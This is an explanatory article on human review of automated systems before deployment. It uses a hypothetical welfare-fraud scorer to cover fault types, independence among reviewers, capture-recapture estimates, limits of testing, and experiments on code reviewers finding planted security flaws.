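# Human review of automated systems before deployment: independent code review and non-technical conceptual review

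## What review before deployment is, and what it is meant to catch

In a pre-deployment review, people examine an automated system before anyone uses it on real cases. Programmers may check the source code for mistakes. Lawyers, caseworkers or members of the public who cannot read code may consider whether the idea behind the system is sound, lawful and fair. Both kinds of review end in advice or in a decision to release, change or stop the system.

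In an imaginary example, a benefits office receives 10,000 welfare applications a year and has enough staff to investigate 500 of them for fraud. It orders a program that gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The program compares each applicant's declared monthly income with the income in the tax records, and it counts missing documents and recent changes of address. It weights each of these signs by how often the sign accompanied an overpayment in the office's old files. Investigators then visit the 500 applicants with the highest scores. All of this is written in the program's specification, which states what the program should do.

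Before launch, reviewers can examine the whole program and the plan behind it. After launch, a person can check individual outputs while the system is in use, which is called operational oversight. For example, an investigator who receives a score can ask whether it seems right for the applicant. She is dealing with a real applicant, but she sees scores one at a time and may never notice that the program treats a whole group badly. Reviewers can look for such patterns before launch, but they have to judge the program before it has been used on real applicants.

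### Why "human in the loop" covers both jobs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used to train the system further. Pilots and weapons officers work with a machine that is already running, while much of the machine-learning work happens earlier. The Berlin research institute HIIG found the same split between professions in *AI under supervision* (2024). Technical descriptions mostly place the human in the development of a system, while regulators mostly mean the person who supervises a system in operation. HIIG's own definition covers both, so a doctor who uses an AI system's first reading of an X-ray and a worker who cleans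 the training data each count as a human in the loop.

Usage has since become looser. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) applies the phrase to experts who review test transcripts of a version proposed for release, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, deployment, operations and governance. Used that broadly, the phrase means only that a person was involved somewhere. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the vagueness is convenient because it lets writers suggest that a system is safe without explaining what the human does.

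Baum and Laux (2026) offer a stricter test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the system can't produce a decision without her contribution, which makes her a gate. She is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and she is able to step in, which makes her a switch. They apply both terms only to running systems, not to design choices or later audits, but the idea of a gate also fits review before deployment quite well. An official whose signature the benefits office needs before launch is a gate on the program's release, even though she will have no part in individual decisions afterwards. An adviser whose letter the office may ignore has no such power to stop the release.

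Before a system is deployed, a reviewer has some chance of finding a mistake that would affect every score from the first day. Other harms are a stronger reason to put most of the effort into oversight after deployment. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps without step-by-step instructions) might do. Both arguments are strong for harms that arise in particular, unforeseen situations, but weaker for mistakes present in every score from the start.

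### Four kinds of review

Reviews differ in who conducts them, what the reviewers can see, what questions they ask and what they can do about their findings. The powers in the table are the usual ones, but a contract, a statute or a company's own rules can expand or limit them.

| Kind of review | Who does it | What they see | What they ask | What power they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Programmers, as a rule colleagues of the author | Source code, often one change at a time | Does the code contain faults? | Delay: they can hold a change back until the author repairs it |
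| Independent code review | Programmers who did not write the system and do not answer to those who did | Source code, specification, test records | The same, with no stake in a favourable answer | Advice, or a veto where a rule grants one |
| Technical audit | Engineers and statisticians, sometimes with lawyers and affected people | Any of the code, the data and the outputs | How accurate is the system, and for whom does it go wrong? | Advice, or findings on which a regulator can act |
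| Conceptual review | Lawyers, caseworkers, subject experts, affected people | A plain account of the aim, data, rule and planned use | Is the idea sound, lawful and fair? | Mostly advice, sometimes delay or a veto |

Many software teams review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague must approve before they join the main code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes developers who wait days for that approval. It proposes that AI agents take over most reviews, with people kept for high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı and Haratian (2026) would keep people at the key decision points of every review. In popular code repositories, 84 percent of pull requests written by AI agents already had either no recorded review or a review by agents alone,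 according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment. "Code review" therefore no longer implies a human reader, so the definition of pre-deployment review needs to specify that people do it.

NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) divides reviewers' independence into three parts. Technical independence means that reviewers form their own view of the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget. A consultant whom the scorer's developers hire, pay and schedule has technical independence at best. The National Academies called independence the most misunderstood feature of such reviews, and warned that tight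 deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the reviews just when a missed error would have serious consequences.

A technical audit can be done without the code. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms in public use and sorted their methods into five types. In a code audit, researchers obtain and analyse the code. In the others, they work from outside by querying the system, building programs that impersonate users, or paying real users to try it. Bandy found code auditing underexplored. Outside methods suit a search engine that anyone can use, but auditors can test a welfare scoring system before launch only if the welfare office gives them access.

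Some audits examine potential harms in depth. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, want auditors of social media platforms to turn a broad risk, such as damage to mental well-being, into a scenario with a particular victim, harm and platform feature. The auditors then test the scenario, using methods that range from inspecting code to surveying users. Developers, lawyers and representatives of the affected groups may take part. Meßmer and Degeling also warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise what it does and neglect its responsibility.

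Conceptual review needs the fewest materials. An honest two-page description of the welfare scorer would be enough to answer many of the reviewer's questions. The description has to be honest because a reviewer who cannot read the code depends on what the developers tell her. If they leave out the changes of address, she will be reviewing a different program from the one they built.

### Verification and validation

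Engineers distinguish between verifying a program and validating it, and a review can do either. To verify a program, a reviewer compares it with its specification to answer the question, in NASA's wording, "Are we building the product right?" To validate it, she compares it with something outside the specification, such as the needs of the people who will use it, to answer "Are we building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the pair of questions to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who put them forward in 1984.

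Verification and validation can give different results, since a program may carry out a foolish rule correctly or a good rule incorrectly. Code review is mostly verification, conceptual review is almost entirely validation, and a technical audit may include some of each. In American banking, however, "validation" covers the whole examination of a model, including checks that the code is correct.

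The engineers' scheme also has a gap, because NASA judges whether a product is the right one by the needs of the mission and the customer. The welfare scorer's customer is the benefits office, not the applicants. A program could meet the office's needs, pass validation, and still do something to applicants that the office has no right to do. It therefore helps to divide faults more finely than the two questions do.

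### Four kinds of fault

A **coding fault** makes the program depart from its specification. Suppose the scorer is specified to compare monthly incomes, but the application form lets people enter weekly wages, and a programmer forgot to convert them. An applicant who earns 300 a week has about 1,300 a month in the tax records. The program treats the 300 as a monthly figure and scores her as if she were hiding three quarters of her income. A programmer who checks the code against the specification could find the missing conversion. A technical auditor could find its effect by noticing that applicants with weekly pay score far higher than the rest. A conceptual reviewer would read that the program compares monthly incomes, which is sensible, and would have no reason to object.

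**Design fault.** The program follows its specification, but the chosen rule, data or measure does not serve the stated aim. The office wants to find fraud, but its old files record every overpayment, including those caused by an applicant's honest mistake or a clerk's typing error. The scorer therefore learns to pick out people with complicated files. Its code matches the specification, so a code review that checks one against the other will pass it. A caseworker who reads the word "overpayment" in a plain description could quickly spot the problem, because she knows where overpayments come from. An auditor could measure how bad it is by sorting a sample of old cases by cause.

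A **purpose fault** is an aim that is unlawful, disproportionate or harmful even if the system works. For example, the law might allow investigators to visit an applicant's home only when they have a concrete reason to suspect that person, while the scorer's purpose is to send them to 500 homes a year based on a ranking. Better data or code would not fix this. A lawyer could see the fault by reading one sentence of the specification, but the programmer's task gives her no reason to question that sentence.

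In a **use fault**, the harm comes from how people apply the output or react to it. The specification defines the score as a way of deciding whom to visit, but the office's staff suspend payments to everyone on the list until the visit has taken place, and some families wait for months. Nothing in the code or the specification requires this. Before launch, a reviewer can only predict such a fault, and the person best placed to do so is probably someone who has worked in the office and knows its backlog. Confirming the fault requires operational oversight after launch.

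A family harmed by any of these faults may well make the same complaint, that the office treated it as a suspect for no good reason, so the complaint alone does not show which fault caused it. The boundary between kinds of fault is also not always clear. If the specification had said only "compare incomes", the programmer who ignored weekly wages would not have violated it, and the same error would count as a design fault. A vaguer specification therefore leaves fewer faults for verification to find.

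### Where the practices came from

Formal code review draws heavily on a procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM set out in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). An inspection team had about four members, made up of the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project to keep the inspection objective. After an overview, each member studied the material alone. The team then met for no more than two hours at a time, while a reader paraphrased the program and covered every branch of its logic at least once. When someone found an error, the moderator noted its type and severity and the meeting moved on. Repairs were made later, and if they affected more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

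Fagan reported that inspections in one IBM project found about two thirds of all the errors detected during development, before any machine testing. In a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82 percent, and six months of use revealed no further errors. These figures come from Fagan himself, who invented the method, and he cautioned that they did not represent every situation. Later researchers doubted whether inspectors need to meet, and one survey of the literature, reported in Communications of the ACM, found that the meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average. Fagan was still defending inspections a quarter of a century later, in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002).

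Fagan's definition of an error matters more here than the percentages. He defined it as a condition that causes a malfunction or prevents "expected or previously specified results", and he told teams not to redesign the program or consider alternatives. Even his "design inspection" examined a program's detailed logic, not whether the program was a good idea. But at least one inspector went slightly beyond these limits. Along with a wrong variable and some wrongly copied bytes, one of Fagan's sample reports includes a remark that the design should allow for a full stop in a person's last name, which required thinking about people's names as well as the code.

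In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made "conceptual soundness" a core part of checking any model, meaning a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Reviewers were to examine the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, compare alternative theories and check whether the data resembled the bank's actual customers or markets. Such a review would have a fair chance of catching the scorer's confusion of overpayment with fraud. It would be less likely to catch the unlawful visits, because it judged models against the bank's own objectives and business uses. Reviewers also needed modelling skills, so this was a conceptual review by specialists. The supervisors wanted reviewers to provide "effective challenge", and said this depended on their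 incentives, competence and influence. Banks were expected to restrict or withhold a model with significant deficiencies until someone had resolved them, and to reject it if the deficiencies were too severe. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the test of conceptual soundness but excludes generative and agentic AI.

A public agency that carries out an algorithmic impact assessment writes down, before it adopts a system, what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed tools for assessing algorithms in *Examining the Black Box*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). Writing an assessment does not in itself give anyone the power to stop the system. Green (2022) proposed adding that power by requiring an agency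 to justify its use of an algorithm and win democratic approval for the justification before adopting the algorithm.

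## What theory says about the limits of review

The power to stop a system is useful only if reviewers notice what is wrong with it. Simple arithmetic, most of it from other fields such as aircraft engineering and wildlife biology, predicts how much they are likely to miss. It applies to both code reviewers and conceptual reviewers.

### Why extra reviewers help less than expected

If each reviewer of the welfare scorer finds 40 percent of its faults, one reviewer misses 60 percent. If a second reviewer works independently, meaning that she is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as any other fault, she misses 60 percent of the remaining faults, which leaves 36 percent of the total. A third independent reviewer reduces this to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

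Now suppose that a quarter of the faults are invisible to everyone on the panel, perhaps because nobody there knows how the office's paper forms work. Each reviewer still finds 40 percent of all the faults, so her record looks as good as before. But she finds them all among the visible three quarters, where she catches 53 percent and misses 47 percent. Three reviewers together miss about 10 percent of the visible faults, or 8 percent of all faults. With the invisible quarter added, about 33 percent of all faults escape.

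| Number of reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if they work independently | Faults that all of them miss, if a quarter are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 33% |
| 5 | 8% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 25% |

The last column stays at or above 25 percent no matter how many reviewers there are. A newcomer who knew the forms and found 40 percent of the invisible faults would lower that figure by ten percentage points, more than the last seven of the ten reviewers combined.

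The general rule comes from a related problem, N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer counts. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why this was unlikely. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails. If programs failed independently, the chance that two fail together would be the square of that average. The actual chance is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero, so even programs written separately fail together more often than independence predicts.

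Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another, 60 percent. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with faults in place of inputs.

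A small departure from independence can greatly reduce the benefit of adding versions. In a case with invented but plausible numbers, Eckhardt and Lee took programs that failed on two inputs in ten thousand and asked how many versions would bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but their model required seventeen. In another case, going beyond seven versions raised the failure rate, because on some inputs most programmers go wrong and their versions outvote the correct ones. Reviewers avoid this last problem as long as one person's finding is enough for it to be reported. If the panel votes on which findings to report, it can reject a correct finding that only the lawyer supports.

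In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

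About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. The programmers had misunderstood the same mathematics in the same way. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. A reviewer can therefore have all three of NASA's kinds of independence (financial, managerial and technical) and still share a developer's misunderstanding because both were taught the same way.

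The experiment covered one problem and programs of about a thousand lines at most, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other problems or programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The share of common faults may have been high because compilers and early tests had already removed the mistakes peculiar to one person. If so, the programmers were less alike than they seem, but a reviewer who arrives after testing would still be left with the faults that people tend to share.

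Panels of AI reviewers run into the same difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a single reading by an AI auditor caught 10.7 percent of faulty programs and eight readings caught 30 percent. If the eight readings had been independent, they would have caught about 60 percent. In a small test by Zietsman (2026), four AI reviewers without a specification all missed the same planted bug.

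Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another reviewer of the same kind. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to fault detection. They proved that repeating one method leaves more faults than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find. Two different methods can leave fewer faults than independence predicts if the faults that are hard to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other.

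Littlewood and colleagues used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven read the code and 36 tested the programs. In the second program, 94 percent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of the readers missed, while 81 percent of the readers missed another that 28 percent of the testers missed. From these rates, they calculated that two code checks would leave 25.3 percent of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing 32.9 percent, and one of each 17.9 percent. The figure for one of each is lower than the 21.7 percent expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the first program, combining the methods was also best, but it would leave slightly more faults than independence predicts.

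Sixteen planted faults are weak evidence for any general figure, but the logic is a good argument for pairing code review with conceptual review. On the welfare scorer, the caseworker has almost no chance of finding the unconverted weekly wages, and the programmer has little chance of questioning the word "overpayment", so a caseworker and a programmer together should find more faults than two caseworkers or two programmers.

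### Estimating what nobody found

After a review, the benefits office wants to know how many faults are left. It can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works on reviewers' lists. If reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then B found 6 of A's 12, so she seems to find about half of all faults. Her 10 should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of shared faults.

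Finding half of A's faults doesn't mean that B found half of all faults, because the faults A found are probably easier for B to find as well. Suppose the program has 30 faults, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding any of the 10 easy ones and a 20 percent chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 8 easy and 4 hard faults, 12 in all, and the two lists share 6.4 easy and 0.8 hard ones, or 7.2. The estimate is then 12 × 12 / 7.2 = 20, which is ten too few. Faults that neither reviewer can find distort the estimate even more, because they affect none of the numbers used to calculate it. If the program had ten such faults, A would still report 12 faults and B 10, with 6 in common.

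Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared such estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents inspected by NASA software professionals. The documents included plans for a cash machine (29 defects) and a parking garage (27). The estimates were mostly too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16 percent. The inspectors read requirements rather than code, so the result is also relevant to conceptual review. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining defects, and proposed correcting it with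 figures from past experience.

The estimate can also be far too high. If a programmer lists 12 faults, a lawyer lists 10 and they share only one, the formula gives a total of 120, but the overlap may be small only because they were looking for different things. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded findings describe the same fault. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason why the method fails for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program generated inputs until it crashes. For reviewers with similar training, the office can still treat the estimate as a rough minimum. It can justify further review if it suggests that faults probably remain, but it is a poor reason to stop looking even if it suggests that none do.

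### Testing and rare failures

A technical auditor can also run the program on sample applications. Suppose she runs 300 and none goes wrong. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and she can work out how far above. If each application goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. She looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a stroke of luck with a chance of only 5 percent:

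(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The failure rate is therefore below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 1 percent, which could mean up to 100 failures in a year of 10,000 applications.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications. The limit is cautious, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several limits compounds the caution. If the auditor's 300 runs show none of ten kinds of failure, adding the ten separate 1 percent limits gives 10 percent, although the same runs put the limit for any of the ten occurring at 1 percent.

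Testing quickly becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. To show that fewer than one application in 10,000 goes wrong, the office would need 30,000 clean runs, or three years' worth of applications. The one-in-a-billion target in Eckhardt and Lee's example would require three billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also concluded that running several versions of the software doesn't help, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently.

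Large language models face a similar gap for a different reason, which is the volume of use. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. By the 3/n rule, a model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail three million times in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues try to narrow the gap by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolating from the most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but an error of up to tenfold is still large when deciding whether to release a model.

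The 3/n rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. If the auditor invents her sample applicants and gives them all monthly salaries, she will learn nothing about how the system handles weekly wages, even from a million clean runs. A programmer who reads the code that compares incomes can spot the missing conversion without a test case that triggers the error.

### What a lay reviewer can calculate

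Reviewers can do some of their most useful arithmetic without access to the program. Suppose the office drops its fixed list of 500 and has the scorer flag everyone above a certain score. Of 10,000 applicants, 3 percent, or 300, have made serious errors in their applications. The program flags 75 percent of them, or 225 people, and wrongly flags 7 percent of the other 9,700, or 679 people. Only about 25 percent of the 904 flags are right, a share statisticians call the precision.

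The developers could truthfully tell the office that their program catches three quarters of serious errors and clears 93 percent of everyone else, and a code reviewer would find nothing to correct. The trouble comes from the base rate. Only 3 percent of applicants made serious errors, and that figure may appear nowhere in the code. If 30 percent had, the same program would produce 2,250 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, a precision of 82 percent.

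A reviewer who cannot read code can still ask how many people apply, how common serious errors are, how many of those errors the program catches and how many other people it flags. She can then multiply to estimate how many people the program will flag correctly and how many wrongly. She would also notice that 904 flags are too many for a staff that can make 500 visits a year. If the office suspends payments until the visit, hundreds of families who did nothing seriously wrong will be stuck in a queue that grows every year.

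Only about 27 of 904 applicants picked at random would have serious errors, so an applicant the program flags is about eight times as likely to have one as an applicant picked by chance. Whether a precision of 25 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the other 75 percent of flagged applicants. It might be fine if they only get a phone call, but indefensible if they miss a rent payment as a result. The office may not even know its base rate, because investigators learn about errors only in the files they open. The reviewer's question is still worth asking, since the office could answer it by checking a few hundred files at random.

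### Measures that stand in for something else

Even the 225 correct flags identified only serious errors. The office wanted to find fraud, which depends on what an applicant intended, and no file records intent directly. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), describe this as a measurement problem long familiar to social scientists. Fraud, like creditworthiness or teacher quality, is an unobservable construct, so developers have to infer it from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it stands for.

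If one serious error in five is fraud, about 45 of the program's 904 flags are cases of fraud, and its precision falls from 25 percent to 5 percent. The usual accuracy test would not reveal this, because the developers would test the program on the old files it learned from, which record overpayments, not fraud.

Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into several parts, and a review can be divided the same way. A measure has face validity if it looks plausible, and content validity if it covers what matters about the construct. A caseworker can judge both from an honest description. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not mainly track something else, such as the number of documents a family has to submit. Checking this takes data and an auditor. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. For example, once applicants learn that a change of address raises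 their score, some may stop reporting moves, making the office's records less accurate.

No measure of fraud will be perfect, including an investigator's hunch, which probably has less evidence behind it than a score does. A reviewer who rejected every imperfect proxy would have to reject most systems and most of the procedures they replace. She can instead ask the office to call the result an overpayment score, since that is what it measures, and to respond to a high score by sending a letter asking for the missing documents rather than an investigator.

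### Collingridge's dilemma

Reviewers can't calculate some of a system's effects because they have not happened yet. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, change is slow and expensive. Before launch, the benefits office can remove one of the signs the scorer uses in an afternoon. Two years later, the office knows that families have waited months for their money, but by then it has retrained its staff, abandoned the old procedure and signed a maintenance contract.

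Pre-deployment review faces a dilemma because it happens when a system is still easy to change but little is known about how it will work in practice. The dilemma is most severe for use faults, which depend on what staff and applicants will do. It is less severe for faults such as the unconverted wages, the unlawful visits and the 679 wrong flags, which reviewers can find before launch by checking the code, the law or the arithmetic.

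The standard reply is to release the system in stages. The office could run the scorer on 500 applicants, keep the old procedure for everyone else, and then decide whether to continue, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model that it dropped after a pilot. At the rates above, those 500 would include 15 people with serious errors. The scorer would flag about 11 of them and 34 others. The office would learn from less than three weeks of applications that most flags were wrong, while it could still easily change course.

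A pilot reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. Common harms show up quickly, but the 3/n rule applies to rare ones. If none of the 500 applicants loses a home over a suspended payment, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or 60 applicants a year. The pilot may also end before applicants learn what raises their scores, and it may be too small to produce the backlog that leads staff to suspend payments. Any harm it does cause falls on real applicants. The office can turn back easily only while it keeps the old procedure running, so reviewers have good reason to ask, before the pilot starts, what results would make the office stop.

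## Controlled tests of people and AI systems reviewing code

The 40 percent of faults that each reviewer found in the arithmetic above was an invented figure. Researchers can measure a real detection rate by planting faults in a program, asking people to review it and counting how many of the faults they report. In 2013, a research team hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known flaws of three kinds. Some allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Others let an attacker plant a script in a page that other people visit, or trick a user's browser into sending a request the user never intended.

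*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which no developer found all seven flaws. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported many real flaws also tended to report many false ones, so what looks like skill may partly be a willingness to raise doubts. The researchers who ran the study concluded that finding a flaw takes several reviewers, which could make manual review too expensive to be practical.

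Code reading does better when compared with running the program. In *A comparison of software verification techniques*, researchers at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory compared it with functional testing, which checks the program's outputs against its specification, and structural testing, which uses inputs chosen to exercise the different parts of the code. Code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, and structural testing was the least effective. In 308 industry inspections recorded over three years, individual engineers found about 53 percent of the faults on average, although some found ten times as many per hour as others.

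The invented figure of 40 percent was fairly close to the average. But an average is a poor guide to whether a particular fault will get through review, because some faults are far easier to notice than others.

### What reviewers are looking for

Much of the recent evidence comes from one group of researchers around the University of Zurich, who recruit developers online and show them code in a browser. In one of these experiments, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues wrote about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays and planted one of two security flaws. Both flaws came from accepting a user's input without checking it. In one version, the program put whatever the user typed as an employee number straight into a database query, which is the textbook form of SQL injection. In the other, employees could buy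 extra days of holiday, and the program would pay them if they entered a negative number.

The 146 participants knew only that the study was about code review. Of the 80 who received the injection flaw, 52 found it, but only 14 of the other 66 noticed the negative holidays. The paper describes injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure compares odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. By percentage, injection was about three times as likely to be found (65% against 21%).

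Braz, Fregnan and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative holidays flaw did. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw, even though they knew there was one and the code was fewer than 150 lines long.

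No group reviewed the code twice without the warning, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found the first time and nobody else found the second time. People seem to have found more security flaws because they were now looking for them. Years of professional experience again made no significant difference. People who often reviewed code did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

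*Less is More* added the missing control group. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues randomly divided 150 developers into four groups and gave them the same 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break. One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that the study was interested in security issues and defined "vulnerability". Two of these groups also received a checklist.

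| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction cost almost nothing. If reviewers missed these flaws independently, it would take about 20 uninstructed reviewers to match one instructed reviewer at finding the logged password, and about four at finding the use of MD5. The first estimate is uncertain because only one uninstructed reviewer found the logged password, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging sensitive information such as card numbers. But both estimates suggest that an organisation should tell its first reviewer what to look for before paying for a second.

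The experiment could not show whether such an instruction makes reviewers miss other faults, because the researchers had made sure that the code had no problems apart from the two vulnerabilities. In ordinary work, few reviewers seem to focus on security without being told to. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on in a review.

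### Checklists and the order of files

Neither checklist significantly improved on the simple instruction, even though both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws and the shorter one contained only questions relevant to the code. Some participants ignored their checklist or read it after they had finished. Others read it but did not know enough to answer its questions, including one who had thought MD5 was a good choice. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said that it helped.

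The 308 industrial inspections also provided no evidence that checklists significantly improved the results. Earlier experiments cited by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had mixed results. A checklist question such as "Does the program use a secure method to store passwords?" can remind a reviewer to check, but she still has to know which methods are secure. In an alternative called perspective-based reading, each inspector reads the code from the point of view of one role, such as a tester or maintainer. An industrial experiment provided evidence that this works for code, which fits the theory that a panel benefits from people who look for different things.

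The order in which files are listed also affects how much attention reviewers give them. Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. To test whether position was the cause, they asked 106 developers to review five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and for some participants the researchers swapped these two files by renaming them.

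One bug left level 2 customers out of a discount, although a comment in the code specified 10 percent off for levels 2 to 4. The odds that a reviewer would find this bug were 64 percent lower when its file came last than when it came first. For example, if half of the reviewers would find it in the first position, about a quarter would find it in the last. The other bug was a missing line that doubled the shipping cost for customers in the UK, and the position of its file made no difference.

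Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines during a review, or that the earlier files use up the reader's working memory. The kind of bug may also matter. A reviewer can spot the missing line from the pattern of the lines around it, but has to compare the code with the comment to find the missing discount, and tired reviewers may skip that step. Two bugs are too few to confirm this. Still, finding the missing discount only required a simple check of the program against its specification, and reviewers did this less well at the end of only five files.

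### Reviewing with an AI's notes

If reviewers find what they are looking for, a list of suspected faults from an AI system could either help them or narrow their attention. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers who saw a comment about one bug did not overlook bugs of other kinds, and the comment reminded them of a problem they did not usually look for.

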